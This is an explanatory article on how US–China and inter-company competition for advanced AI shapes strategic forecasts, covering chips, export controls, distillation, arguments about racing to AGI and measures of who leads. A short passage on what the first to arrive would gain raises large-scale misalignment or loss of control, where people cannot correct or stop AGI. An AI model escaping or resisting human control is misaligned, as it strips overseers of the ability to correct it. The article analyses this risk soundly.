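# Competition for advanced AI as a driver of strategic forecasts

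## The rivals, the terms and the kinds of forecast

Competition for advanced AI is the rivalry among states and companies to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence systems. The United States and China are the dominant rivals among states, and the best-known companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Governments, think tanks and researchers base many of their forecasts on this rivalry. Analysts who expect the rivals to speed each other up usually predict that powerful systems will arrive sooner, with less time for safety testing, than analysts who expect each rival to go at its own pace.

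An AI race is a contest in which rivals speed up AI development because each expects to gain by being ahead or to lose by being behind. Analysts disagree about whether the United States and China are in one. Racing dynamics occur when one rival's speed pushes others to go faster, or take more risk, than they would choose alone. The frontier means the most capable AI models at a given time and the companies that build them.

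### Two contests and where they meet

Companies compete for customers, investors and staff, while states compete for military and economic power. The two contests overlap when a government funds, restricts, buys from or takes over a company.

Private companies pay for most AI work, whereas public money paid for much of the early work on nuclear physics, spaceflight and the internet. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, Segal compares roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on nondefence AI research in fiscal 2025 with more than $109 billion of US private investment in AI in 2024. The comparison overstates the imbalance because it leaves out defence spending. Even so, Washington probably has little influence over the pace of research through its grants, and its other powers matter more.

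One of those powers is control of trade. In January 2026 the US government approved sales to China of the H200, one of the best AI chips made by the American company Nvidia, but Beijing told Chinese AI companies to hold off on buying it, to protect China's own chip industry. This account comes from *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast essay from the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, whose presenter would accept a slowdown for the sake of safety. Nvidia wanted to sell and Chinese companies needed chips, so the Chinese government's strategy overrode commercial interests on both sides.

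Governments are also customers. In late 2025 and early 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk while US forces were using Anthropic's Claude model in operations in Iran, and Segal reads the designation as an apparent attempt to punish the company. China's policy of military-civil fusion speeds the flow of AI and other dual-use technology to its armed forces. Outright takeover would be the most extreme form of government involvement. Segal leaves open whether the firms or the state should govern AI.

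### The rivals in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google largely make up the American frontier, according to Gul's Fortune commentary *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026), which also lists xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia as builders of models. According to TecAdmin's trade roundup *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Google released three Gemini 4 models between 10 and 18 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Releases this close together are consistent with a race, but ordinary product schedules could also explain them.

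China's list of competitors is longer. The start-ups best known abroad are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), but Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and many others also have their own model families. Even Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a model in June 2026, LongCat 2.0, which it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of that month, LongCat was among the top three models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Gul concludes that China can stay in the contest even if one or two of its companies falter. A forecast about China should therefore not rest on DeepSeek alone.

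Spreading AI development across several companies also has a disadvantage for China. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic take in, and the Chinese companies have far less computing power to share.

Other governments mostly hope to hold one part of the supply chain. Segal names the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea. Segal also reports that the United States produced forty notable models in 2024, China fifteen and Europe three.

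### What the rivals compete for

Chips come first because they supply compute, the computing power that companies use to train and run AI models. Segal puts the US share of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 at about 75 percent, five times China's 15 percent. (GPUs are the processors that do most AI work.) In late 2026, 80,000 Hours used other people's estimates to put US computing power at roughly 16 times China's. The two figures have different dates and may not cover the same machines, so a forecaster should use one definition throughout.

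Renting complicates any count of computing power by location. US rules long barred Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies but let those companies rent the same chips in data centres abroad. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, to train a model on about 300 rented servers and take it home. A count by location would have credited that computing power to Malaysia. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes how the US has since tightened its rules on renting to Chinese companies, and cites a Reuters report that Zhipu has delayed releases because it lacks chips.

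Data centres also need electricity, and the White House sees the United States at a disadvantage in supplying it. *America's AI Action Plan*, its 2025 policy document, says that US energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly expanded its grid.

The investment and revenue figures above suggest that the United States has the advantage in capital. Researchers are more evenly divided. China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, by Segal's figure, while the United States attracts the most talented ones. 80,000 Hours adds that more and more of the researchers who studied in China are staying there to work.

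The sharpest dispute over data concerns the outputs of other companies' models. In distillation, a company sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Anthropic claims that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. Anthropic is an interested party, and several leading Chinese companies deny that their progress came from distillation. Distillation is one form of fast following, which means keeping close to a leader by using its published ideas, model outputs, cheaper data or stolen secrets.

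None of these inputs is a capable model. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian warns that American debate about China often mistakes resources for useful capabilities and ambitions for achievements. The warning also applies to official plans.

### How the race entered official planning

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. In DigiChina's English *Full Translation* (2017), the council described AI as "a new focus of international competition". China was to keep pace with the world's advanced level by 2020, reach a world-leading level in some technologies by 2025, and become the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030. Its core AI industry was to be worth more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, more than 400 billion by 2025 and more than 1 trillion by 2030. The council also acknowledged a gap with developed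 countries and listed high-end chips among the things China lacked.

The United States acted on that weakness five years later, on 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced computing chips, supercomputer components and chipmaking equipment. Licence applications to supply Chinese-owned plants that made logic chips at or below 16 or 14 nanometres would face a "presumption of denial". The stated grounds were weapons, military decision-making and surveillance. In the release announcing the rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), an assistant secretary also cited China's aim of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030 as part of the case for restriction.

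The law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) reported that, at a briefing six days later, officials tied the controls to the goal of keeping "as large of a lead as possible", a phrase from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan. That goal sets no limit on the lead, and when Qian asked people in Washington in 2026 how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer.

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering, on 20 January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's own paper, describes the training. DeepSeek first collected thousands of examples of readable, step-by-step thinking, then applied reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. After further training on both reasoning and general writing, it applied reinforcement learning again to make the model more helpful and less harmful.

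The reported training cost drew more attention than the method. According to ThePrint, DeepSeek's researchers had said that V3, the model underneath R1, cost less than $6 million to train on Nvidia's lower-capability H800 chips, a figure that excludes R1 itself. A week after R1's release, Nvidia lost $593 billion of market value in one day, according to *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* (Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, 2025). The investor Marc Andreessen spoke of AI's "Sputnik moment", and many people concluded that the export controls had failed. 80,000 Hours disagrees, arguing that the controls do hold China back where officials enforce them.

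On 23 July 2025 the Trump administration published "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan". The plan contains more than 90 federal actions to speed up innovation, build infrastructure and lead in international diplomacy and security, including stricter enforcement of the chip controls. In the opening lines, quoted by Asia Times, the administration argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards for the technology and gain both economically and militarily.

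### AGI and superintelligence

Much of the argument about winning concerns systems that do not yet exist, or whose existence people dispute. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Organisations define it differently, so two forecasts of "AGI by 2030" may refer to different events. Readers have to check each report's definition before comparing dates.

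Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best people in nearly all cognitive work. Segal defines it more strictly, as a hypothetical AI that surpasses human intelligence across all fields. A system that outdid every scientist but wrote mediocre novels might meet the first definition but would not meet Segal's. Many leaders of frontier companies expect scaling laws to continue to hold, meaning that models would keep improving predictably as their size, data and computing power grow. In that case, Segal writes, superintelligence could arrive within three to five years. Other researchers are more sceptical.

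### Scenario, forecast and conditional forecast

A scenario is a coherent account of a possible future, without a probability. A forecast is a claim about the future with a date and a probability, so that someone can score it. A conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition is met. The table shows all three forms for the question of whether a US company will have the strongest model at the end of 2028. The percentages are invented for illustration.

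| Form | Wording | How to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | In 2027 Washington stops Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. They fall back on domestic chips, and at the end of 2028 a US company still has the strongest model. | By whether the story hangs together. There is no probability to score. |
| Forecast | There is an 84% chance that a US company will have the strongest model on 31 December 2028. | By the result on that date. |
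| Conditional forecast | If the US government orders no slowdown of frontier development before that date, the chance is 90%. | By the result, but only if no slowdown occurs. Otherwise the forecast is void. |

The two percentages must be consistent. Suppose the forecaster sees an 80% chance of no slowdown, and a 60% chance that a US company would still lead if one occurred. The overall chance that a US company leads is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84. Anyone who publishes 90% as the plain forecast has assumed, without saying so, that no slowdown will happen. Each detail added to a scenario makes it more vivid, which can make it seem more likely, but the whole scenario can never be more probable than its least probable part.

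"Strongest model" also has to be defined by a measure, and in November 2026 different measures gave different rankings. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Arena ranks models by users' blind votes. Its overall table, as given in ITHome's weekly ranking *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), had Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, Fable 5.2 seventh and the best Chinese model twenty-second. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* merges many benchmarks into a single scale, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) suggests that those two models were its top two.

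All of these leaders are American, so the choice among the three measures would have changed the answer to a question about which company leads, but not about which country leads. The forecaster also has to decide whether models with restricted access count. For example, Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, mainly to organisations it has verified.

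### The order of work

A forecaster who reasons from competition has to settle several questions in order. The first is whether there is a race at all and what the winner would gain, because rivals who want different things have less reason to hurry each other. The second is who leads and by how much, since a company or government with a long lead can be more cautious than a close follower may feel able to be. The forecaster can then estimate whether the rivals will choose speed or restraint, and after that what their choices mean for safety work and government policy. Finally, the forecaster decides how sure one can be and states that as a probability with a date.

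## Deciding whether there is a race and what the winner would gain

People who want the United States to race China to AGI rely on an argument with four premises:

1. The rival is pursuing the same goal, or soon will be.
2. The first to reach it will gain a large and lasting advantage.
3. Our side's victory would be better than theirs.
4. Racing raises our chance of winning by enough to outweigh the extra risk of disaster.

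The argument fails if any of its four premises is false, so modest doubts about each one add up. A forecaster who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the chance that all four are true at about 41 percent.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). The Trump administration shares his conclusion and called winning the race "imperative" in its 2025 action plan. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct a similar argument to attack it. They add the assumption that AGI is feasible soon, which they accept for the sake of argument.

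### Whether China is pursuing the same goal

In 2024 Aschenbrenner ranked China's best models with those of second-tier American companies, and he did not claim that China was already racing. He predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would recognize the importance of AGI as AI revenue grew rapidly and trillion-dollar computing clusters were built, and that China could then catch up by outbuilding the United States and stealing its methods. In the previous decade China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. Its chips were behind the best but, in his view, good enough. He thought someone could explain the key algorithms in a one-hour call. He compared China with Google, which looked far behind OpenAI in late 2022 and was competing seriously a year and a half later.

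In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China "is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely questioned Helberg's claim the same day in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*.

Jacob Stokes, a China specialist, looked at China's aims through four lenses in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He concluded that the truth is a messy mix of all four. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and it may never do so. According to Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026), an Italian summary of the report, Stokes finds that AGI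 is not a formal national goal, although China's fifteenth Five-Year Plan mentions exploring paths towards it.

Much of China's visible effort goes into adoption, low prices, open models and robots. *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, reports that ByteDance's Doubao chatbot has passed 100 million daily users, and that people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times and built over 180,000 other models from them. It also puts China's share of the world's industrial robot installations at 54 percent. The motives are mostly commercial. Alibaba gives Qwen away to sell cloud services, and Zhipu earns more than 60 percent of its revenue by helping businesses use AI.

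These figures are better evidence of what Chinese companies sell than of what they ultimately want. OpenAI also earns its money from chatbots and business customers, yet it aims to build AGI. Several Chinese companies have openly stated the same aim. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that AGI was the company's goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a starting point on the way to superintelligence. The spending on robots is ambiguous too, because some researchers think AI could also reach general intelligence by acting in the physical world and learning how it works.

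Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese companies' focus on price and adoption to both constraints on the industry and Beijing's policy. If companies avoid the frontier because they lack chips, a larger supply could turn them towards it. But if they are following Beijing's preference for factories and hospitals that use AI, they would mostly keep competing on price and adoption even with more chips.

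On this evidence, the first premise is true of some Chinese companies but unproven for the Chinese state. Aschenbrenner's forecast that the Party will wake up may still come true, but it is a political forecast, and Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* finds his dated forecasts more convincing for computing and energy than for political coalitions.

### What the first to arrive would gain

A first-mover advantage is any gain that comes from being first, and it may fade within months. A decisive strategic advantage is much larger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2014 as a level of superiority that would let its holder achieve "complete world domination". Researchers at RAND, a US think tank, distinguish temporary gains from self-reinforcing ones, in which the economic benefits of an early lead make it increasingly hard for the rival to compete. Higher earnings for the leader this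 year are evidence only of a temporary gain.

Aschenbrenner argues that the winner's advantage would be decisive, and uses the 1991 Gulf War as an example. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, yet the US-led coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the result to the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Each year of lead would then equal more than ten ordinary years, so a lead of two or three years would create a gap like the one in Iraq. If AI systems improved themselves very quickly, a lead of a few months might be enough.

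This argument leaves out the step from designing weapons to fielding them. The coalition had already built its weapons and trained people to use them, whereas a lead in AI research produces designs. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to close that gap. The political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, whom Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, think it rather unlikely that AI progress will turn quickly into military dominance, and progress in robotics has been slow compared with progress in software. A country that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons is also very hard to dominate. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore depends on his claim that better sensors and swarms of tiny drones could find and disable a rival's nuclear forces, which cannot yet be tested.

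In the CNAS report, Stokes instead assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and asks how a country would turn it into power. AGI would have to perform specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes it might not produce power at all. He lists five mechanisms through which AGI could shift power between the two countries, and the case for a lasting advantage differs from one to the next.

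**Economic growth and productive capacity.** Aschenbrenner thinks growth of tens of percent a year is plausible. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) agrees that AI able to do every human task would bring explosive growth, but does not analyze that case. The gain depends on adoption as well as invention. If the follower gets a comparable system a year later but its factories adopt it two years sooner than the leader's, the follower may grow faster.

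**Influence over the global information environment.** A country whose models answer many of the world's questions could shape what people read and believe. But users do not automatically choose the most capable model. A foreign ministry or a start-up may prefer a free model that it can run on its own machines, and Chinese companies are strong in such models. Stokes advises Washington to offer other countries alternatives that respect their freedom to choose. This advice would make little sense if having AGI were enough to win those countries over.

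**New military capabilities** could give the winner the largest advantage, for the reasons Aschenbrenner gives, but this advantage also depends the most on production. Hacking is an exception because software doesn't have to be manufactured, so a short lead might matter more in cyber operations than in drones or missiles.

Large-scale misalignment or loss of control could take power away from the leader. The country that builds AGI first is also the first to risk people being unable to correct or stop it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use this risk to argue against the idea of a sudden victory. A very fast takeoff might produce a huge gap in capability, but it would also raise the chance that no human government controls the result.

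Stokes recommends programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society and preserve social cohesion. A leading country that automated millions of jobs in a few years might grow wealthier but also face an angry electorate. A follower could learn from the leader's mistakes, but it would also have to cope with the spillovers.

In an interview in Homeland Security News Wire's *Who'll Win AI Race?*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman argues that the AI race has no finish line and will simply go on. He compares frontier companies to makers of faster and faster cars. A racing driver cares about the difference between 400 and 500 miles an hour, but it is irrelevant to nearly everyone else. The market for the very best model may therefore shrink as cheaper ones become good enough. Furman makes an exception for cybersecurity and some cutting-edge research. The military argument depends on those fields, so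 his analogy is stronger against the economic version of the second premise than against the military one. The analogy also assumes that the fastest car does not help to design the next one, whereas AI that speeds up AI research would do that.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object more directly that the leader may need a large lead to dominate its rivals. If AI capability advances through numbered levels, domination may require reaching level 30 while the rival is still at level 15. Advocates of racing seem to imagine that, at some level, a lead of one level is enough. Large leads are hard to build because returns to extra computing power diminish and followers can copy published methods, distil the leader's models or steal from the leader. Most observers put AI companies' security at two or three on a common five-level scale, where five means protection against top-priority operations by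 a well-resourced state. A follower that expected to lose might also resort to sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not consider these arguments conclusive, since one algorithmic breakthrough might lead to others and companies might improve their security.

For a forecaster, what leaders believe about the second premise can matter as much as whether it is true. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes how RAND tested this in exercises about the day after an AGI appears. Participants who thought AGI brought a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the US government's normal procedures.

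### Whose victory would be better

Aschenbrenner supports the third premise by describing what an authoritarian government could do with superintelligence. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who might refuse orders. He imagines robotic forces that obey one leader perfectly, along with mass surveillance and near-perfect lie detection, so that neither a coup nor a revolt could succeed. He cites the Chinese government's detention of a million Uyghurs and its suppression of Hong Kong as evidence of how it uses its power. He favours democracies because they can discover and correct their errors, which a permanent dictatorship could not do, so his argument does not depend on American values being correct.

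Company leaders make similar arguments. Financial Express' *Anthropic says AGI could arrive by 2028* summarises a paper in which Anthropic warns that authoritarian governments could use advanced AI for surveillance and cyber warfare. Anthropic wants democracies to hold a lead of one to two years. It would benefit commercially from the restrictions it recommends on its Chinese competitors.

The education writer Stefan Bauschard, in *The Race to What?* (2026), accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. He objects that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

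Aschenbrenner's own writing supports another objection. He writes that anyone who held such power would find the temptation to use it terrible and hard to resist, which must include an American president or the head of an American company. The third premise compares a Chinese victory with an American one in which courts, elections and Congress still restrain the winner, but those restraints might not survive wartime haste. The third premise also depends on the second, because if no one can dominate permanently, a Chinese lead would be a serious setback from which other countries could recover.

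Analysts can forecast a race without accepting this premise. Washington and Beijing each have to believe it only about themselves.

### Whether racing is worth the risk

Advocates of racing often argue that moving faster is safer. Aschenbrenner thinks the greatest danger is a close contest, in which neither side dares to pause. A comfortable lead would give the leader time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add two more arguments on the advocates' behalf. The first is that safety researchers may need powerful models to study, and eventually to use as assistants, so slower progress on AI could mean slower progress on safety. The second is that if AGI would cure diseases and make people richer, delaying it would also delay those benefits.

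The first of these arguments works only if the leader uses its lead to slow down. Qian found in Washington in 2026 that nobody could say how large a lead would be enough. A government that always wants a larger lead will never consider it safe to slow down.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question how much safety work a race permits. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers who would have had twelve months to study a model before the next, more dangerous one arrives have only six. Many safety tests also lose their value when nobody is willing to act on a bad result. Technical work addresses only some of the risks. The rest call for laws, treaties and public debate, which take time and don't move faster when computers do.

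Comparing the rise in the chance of winning with the rise in the chance of disaster is not enough, because the outcomes are not equally good or bad. Let *w* be the chance that the United States wins if there is no disaster, and *d* the chance of disaster. Score an American victory at 100, a Chinese victory at *r* and a disaster at *x*. The expected value is then:

(1 − *d*) × [100*w* + *r*(1 − *w*)] + *dx*

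Suppose that racing raises *w* from 60 to 75 percent and *d* from 5 to 15 percent. These numbers are invented to illustrate what the answer depends on.

| Score for a Chinese victory (*r*) | Score for a disaster (*x*) | Value of restraint | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 64.6 | 68.0 |
| 60 | 0 | 79.8 | 76.5 |
| 20 | −100 | 59.6 | 53.0 |

In the first row, racing is slightly better. Racing becomes the worse option if a Chinese victory is less terrible than the advocate thinks, or if a disaster is much worse than losing. Two people can therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to race. The calculation also treats China's behaviour as fixed, whereas in game-theoretic models each side's best choice depends on the other's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a country should race if it were certain that its rival would race regardless,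 but they argue that such certainty is unrealistic.

### Three tests for a race

An analyst can classify a contest by asking whether it has a finish line, whether second place keeps its value, and whether each side reacts to the other's moves. The first two questions concern what the winner gains, and the third concerns whether the rivals are racing at all. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are stricter, reserving the word "race" for a contest with a clear end state, and they note that nobody speaks of a GDP race. But rivals can push each other to move faster without a finish line, which still adds risk.

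| Contest | Finish line | Value of second place | Reaction to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–45 | A working bomb | High | The US reacted to a German effort that had stalled |
| Missile gap, late 1950s | None | High | The US reacted to its own overestimate |
| AI companies, 2026 | None agreed | High so far, but investors may expect it to fall | Probable |

The Manhattan Project is the favourite analogy in Washington. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group linked to the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, used it in a 2025 memo, *Big Ideas to Ensure America Wins the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Competition*. The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb. In 1942 Germany's army gave up hope of building one during the war, and in late 1944 Allied investigators found evidence of this in captured papers. The United States carried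 on and tested its bomb in July 1945.

That history supports the claim that there was a real finish line, which the Americans reached first, but it weakens the claim that the winner gains a decisive advantage. Four years of monopoly did not let the United States dominate the Soviet Union. The Soviets tested their own bomb in August 1949, with help from spies, and being second did not stop them from deterring the United States. An advocate of racing can answer that the first atomic bombs were few and did not help to design better ones, while AI might improve itself. The analogy supports a decisive advantage only if that difference is large.

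The missile gap shows how weak the evidence for a rival's lead can be. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed gap in 1960. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States was well ahead, and it went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Its buildup was largely a response to forecasts of Soviet deployments rather than to the deployments themselves. Neither side could reach a final victory by building missiles, since the other could always build more, and a smaller force that could survive an attack still had great value.

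Today's AI companies meet the first premise more clearly than the two countries do. The White House economists note that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Google all aim to create AGI or superintelligence. The companies define these terms differently, so there is no agreed finish line. Second place has been valuable so far, since both OpenAI and Anthropic earn large revenues. But Furman points out that the companies' valuations and spending make sense only if the winner takes most of the market, as Google did in search.

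Whether competitors are reacting to each other is the hardest test to apply from outside. Frontier releases that fall close together could reflect rivalry or coincidence. Google's turn to AI after ChatGPT is better evidence of rivalry, because its behaviour changed after a rival's move. Similar evidence would be a company bringing forward a release or shortening a safety test soon after a competitor's announcement. The direction of the change matters too. Beijing's decision to hold its companies back from Nvidia's H200 chips was a reaction to an American move, but it deprived China of computing power that could have sped up its AI.

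The two governments may find it just as hard to tell when the race between them has ended. CNAS divides the future contest into four phases: both countries pursue AGI, one is about to achieve it, one has it, and then both do. Stokes adds that the phases could blur if AGI arrives gradually or if outsiders cannot observe it.

### How a forecast can help to cause a race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, warned in a 2018 paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, that talk of a race is dangerous in itself. Even if neither side has begun to hurry, such talk can make each see the other as a threat and make cooperation harder. It can also help start a race by persuading them to cut corners.

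The mechanism starts when analysts in one country predict that the rival will race. Their government responds by giving its own companies more money and restricting the rival's. The rival's leaders take these measures as evidence that the first country wants to dominate them, and they speed up. The analysts then cite the acceleration as proof that they were right. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, one country's racing makes its rival think that it must race to avoid domination, and makes mutual restraint look impossible when it might not be.

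Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the US fear of falling behind in AI to China's 2017 plan for the technology. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American innovation would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while Palantir and Scale AI, whose leaders had warned of China, won large defence contracts. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America says it is an open secret in Washington that you can get anything done if you "attach the word China" to it. This history is a reason to check the evidence of people who profit from such warnings, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

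The Chinese half of the theory is less certain. AGI has moved up Beijing's agenda since the export controls of 2022, as the theory predicts. But China announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI, before most of the American race talk. Aschenbrenner expects that visible progress would alert the Party to AGI's importance whatever Americans said. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* takes the middle position that China's choice will depend partly on how fast Beijing thinks AI is advancing and how hard it would be to catch up. US policy can affect how hard it is to catch up. To show that American words or actions caused China to accelerate, one would want evidence that Chinese officials cited them when changing a budget or a plan.

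Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in 2025 and found that neither China's public rhetoric nor its investment supported the claim that it was racing to AGI. He also co-wrote the research behind the *Transformer* article, so his finding and the article's are not independent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise concluded in 2025 that there was no race yet. Governments were investing little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between companies and countries, and many developers still published their models. This is good evidence that no state-run race was under way, but weaker evidence about companies, which can race using private money and still hire each other's staff.

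A forecaster can allow for this feedback by making the forecast conditional. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 50 percent chance that China starts a state AGI programme by 2030 if the United States starts one, and a 20 percent chance if it does not. If the chance of an American programme is 30 percent, the overall chance of a Chinese one is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.29. Now suppose an influential report persuades Washington and doubles the chance of an American programme to 60 percent. The chance of a Chinese programme rises to 0.38, although nothing in China has changed. Publishing the two conditional figures lets readers see how much of the danger depends on their own government.

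A forecast of a race could also make the race less likely if it convinced enough officials that an all-out race would endanger US security. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that such a race, driven by the expectation of an overwhelming first-mover advantage, would itself do so. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

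### Why "the AI race" misleads

The historian Niall Ferguson, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. The race between the superpowers is itself made up of several contests. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* compares the United States and China on seven dimensions: policy, hardware, models and software, energy, finance, society and the economy, and military and security. The United States has its clearest advantage in hardware, while China's lead in energy is growing.

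An analyst who merges these contests will read success in one as progress in another. Qwen's 700 million downloads are evidence that developers like free, capable models, but poor evidence that Alibaba is close to AGI. Similarly, a forecaster can infer little from Claude's lead on a benchmark index about whose AI will run hospitals in Indonesia or factories in Brazil. Merging the contests also leads to worse policy advice, because export controls on chips may slow the training of Chinese frontier models but do very little about China's lead in robots.

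Assuming a single race also distorts how people read intelligence. Il Quotidiano del Sud reports that Stokes considers AI harder to monitor than a nuclear programme, because chips, data centres, power stations and skilled engineers all have civilian uses. A large new data centre in China might be meant for training an AGI or for serving Doubao's 100 million users. Someone who already believes in a single race will count it as a step towards AGI, much as American estimators in the 1950s assumed there were Soviet missiles where they lacked evidence.

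Forecasters can fix this by writing a separate question for each contest. One might ask which country's company will have the highest score on a named index at the end of 2028, and another which country's models will have the most business users in Southeast Asia on that date. China could easily lose the first contest and win the second. A third question might ask whether Beijing will by then have announced a national programme with AGI as its stated goal, which would test whether the Chinese government has joined the race that Americans say they are running.

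## Measuring who leads and by how much

Who leads in AI, and by how much, depends heavily on the measure. In October 2026, analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese model 3 percent behind the best American one, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. A month later, the gap on the Artificial Analysis index was 18 points out of 65, or 28 percent. Researchers at SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, compared three metrics in March 2026 and found that the measured gap varied almost fivefold.

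### What each yardstick misses

Compute indicates what a country could build. Segal's national totals closely match those in a Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security, but such totals don't show how many companies share the chips. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. A government that pooled its companies' chips in one project could narrow the gap with the leading companies without buying more chips. Chip counts also don't measure how well the chips work. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years.

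The American lead looks largest when measured by private investment. US companies attracted $285.9 billion in 2025, about 23 times the $12.4 billion that Chinese companies attracted, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S.* The comparison leaves out much of the money that China's government puts into AI through state guidance funds. Spending also takes time to become data centres and models, so it is a better indicator of future leads than of the present one.

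Adoption figures reflect price as well as capability, so a Chinese company could gain users for years while its models fell further behind. 80,000 Hours reports that ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week. Outside China, however, Chinese models are gaining customers because they cost less, according to Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026). The Decoder reports that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.4 mini in five of seven tests run by the US government.

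Benchmarks measure the models themselves, but only on the tasks in the test. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Axios' headline, *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), is a much broader claim than that result supports. In Arena's broader ranking for text, Kimi K3 finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June.

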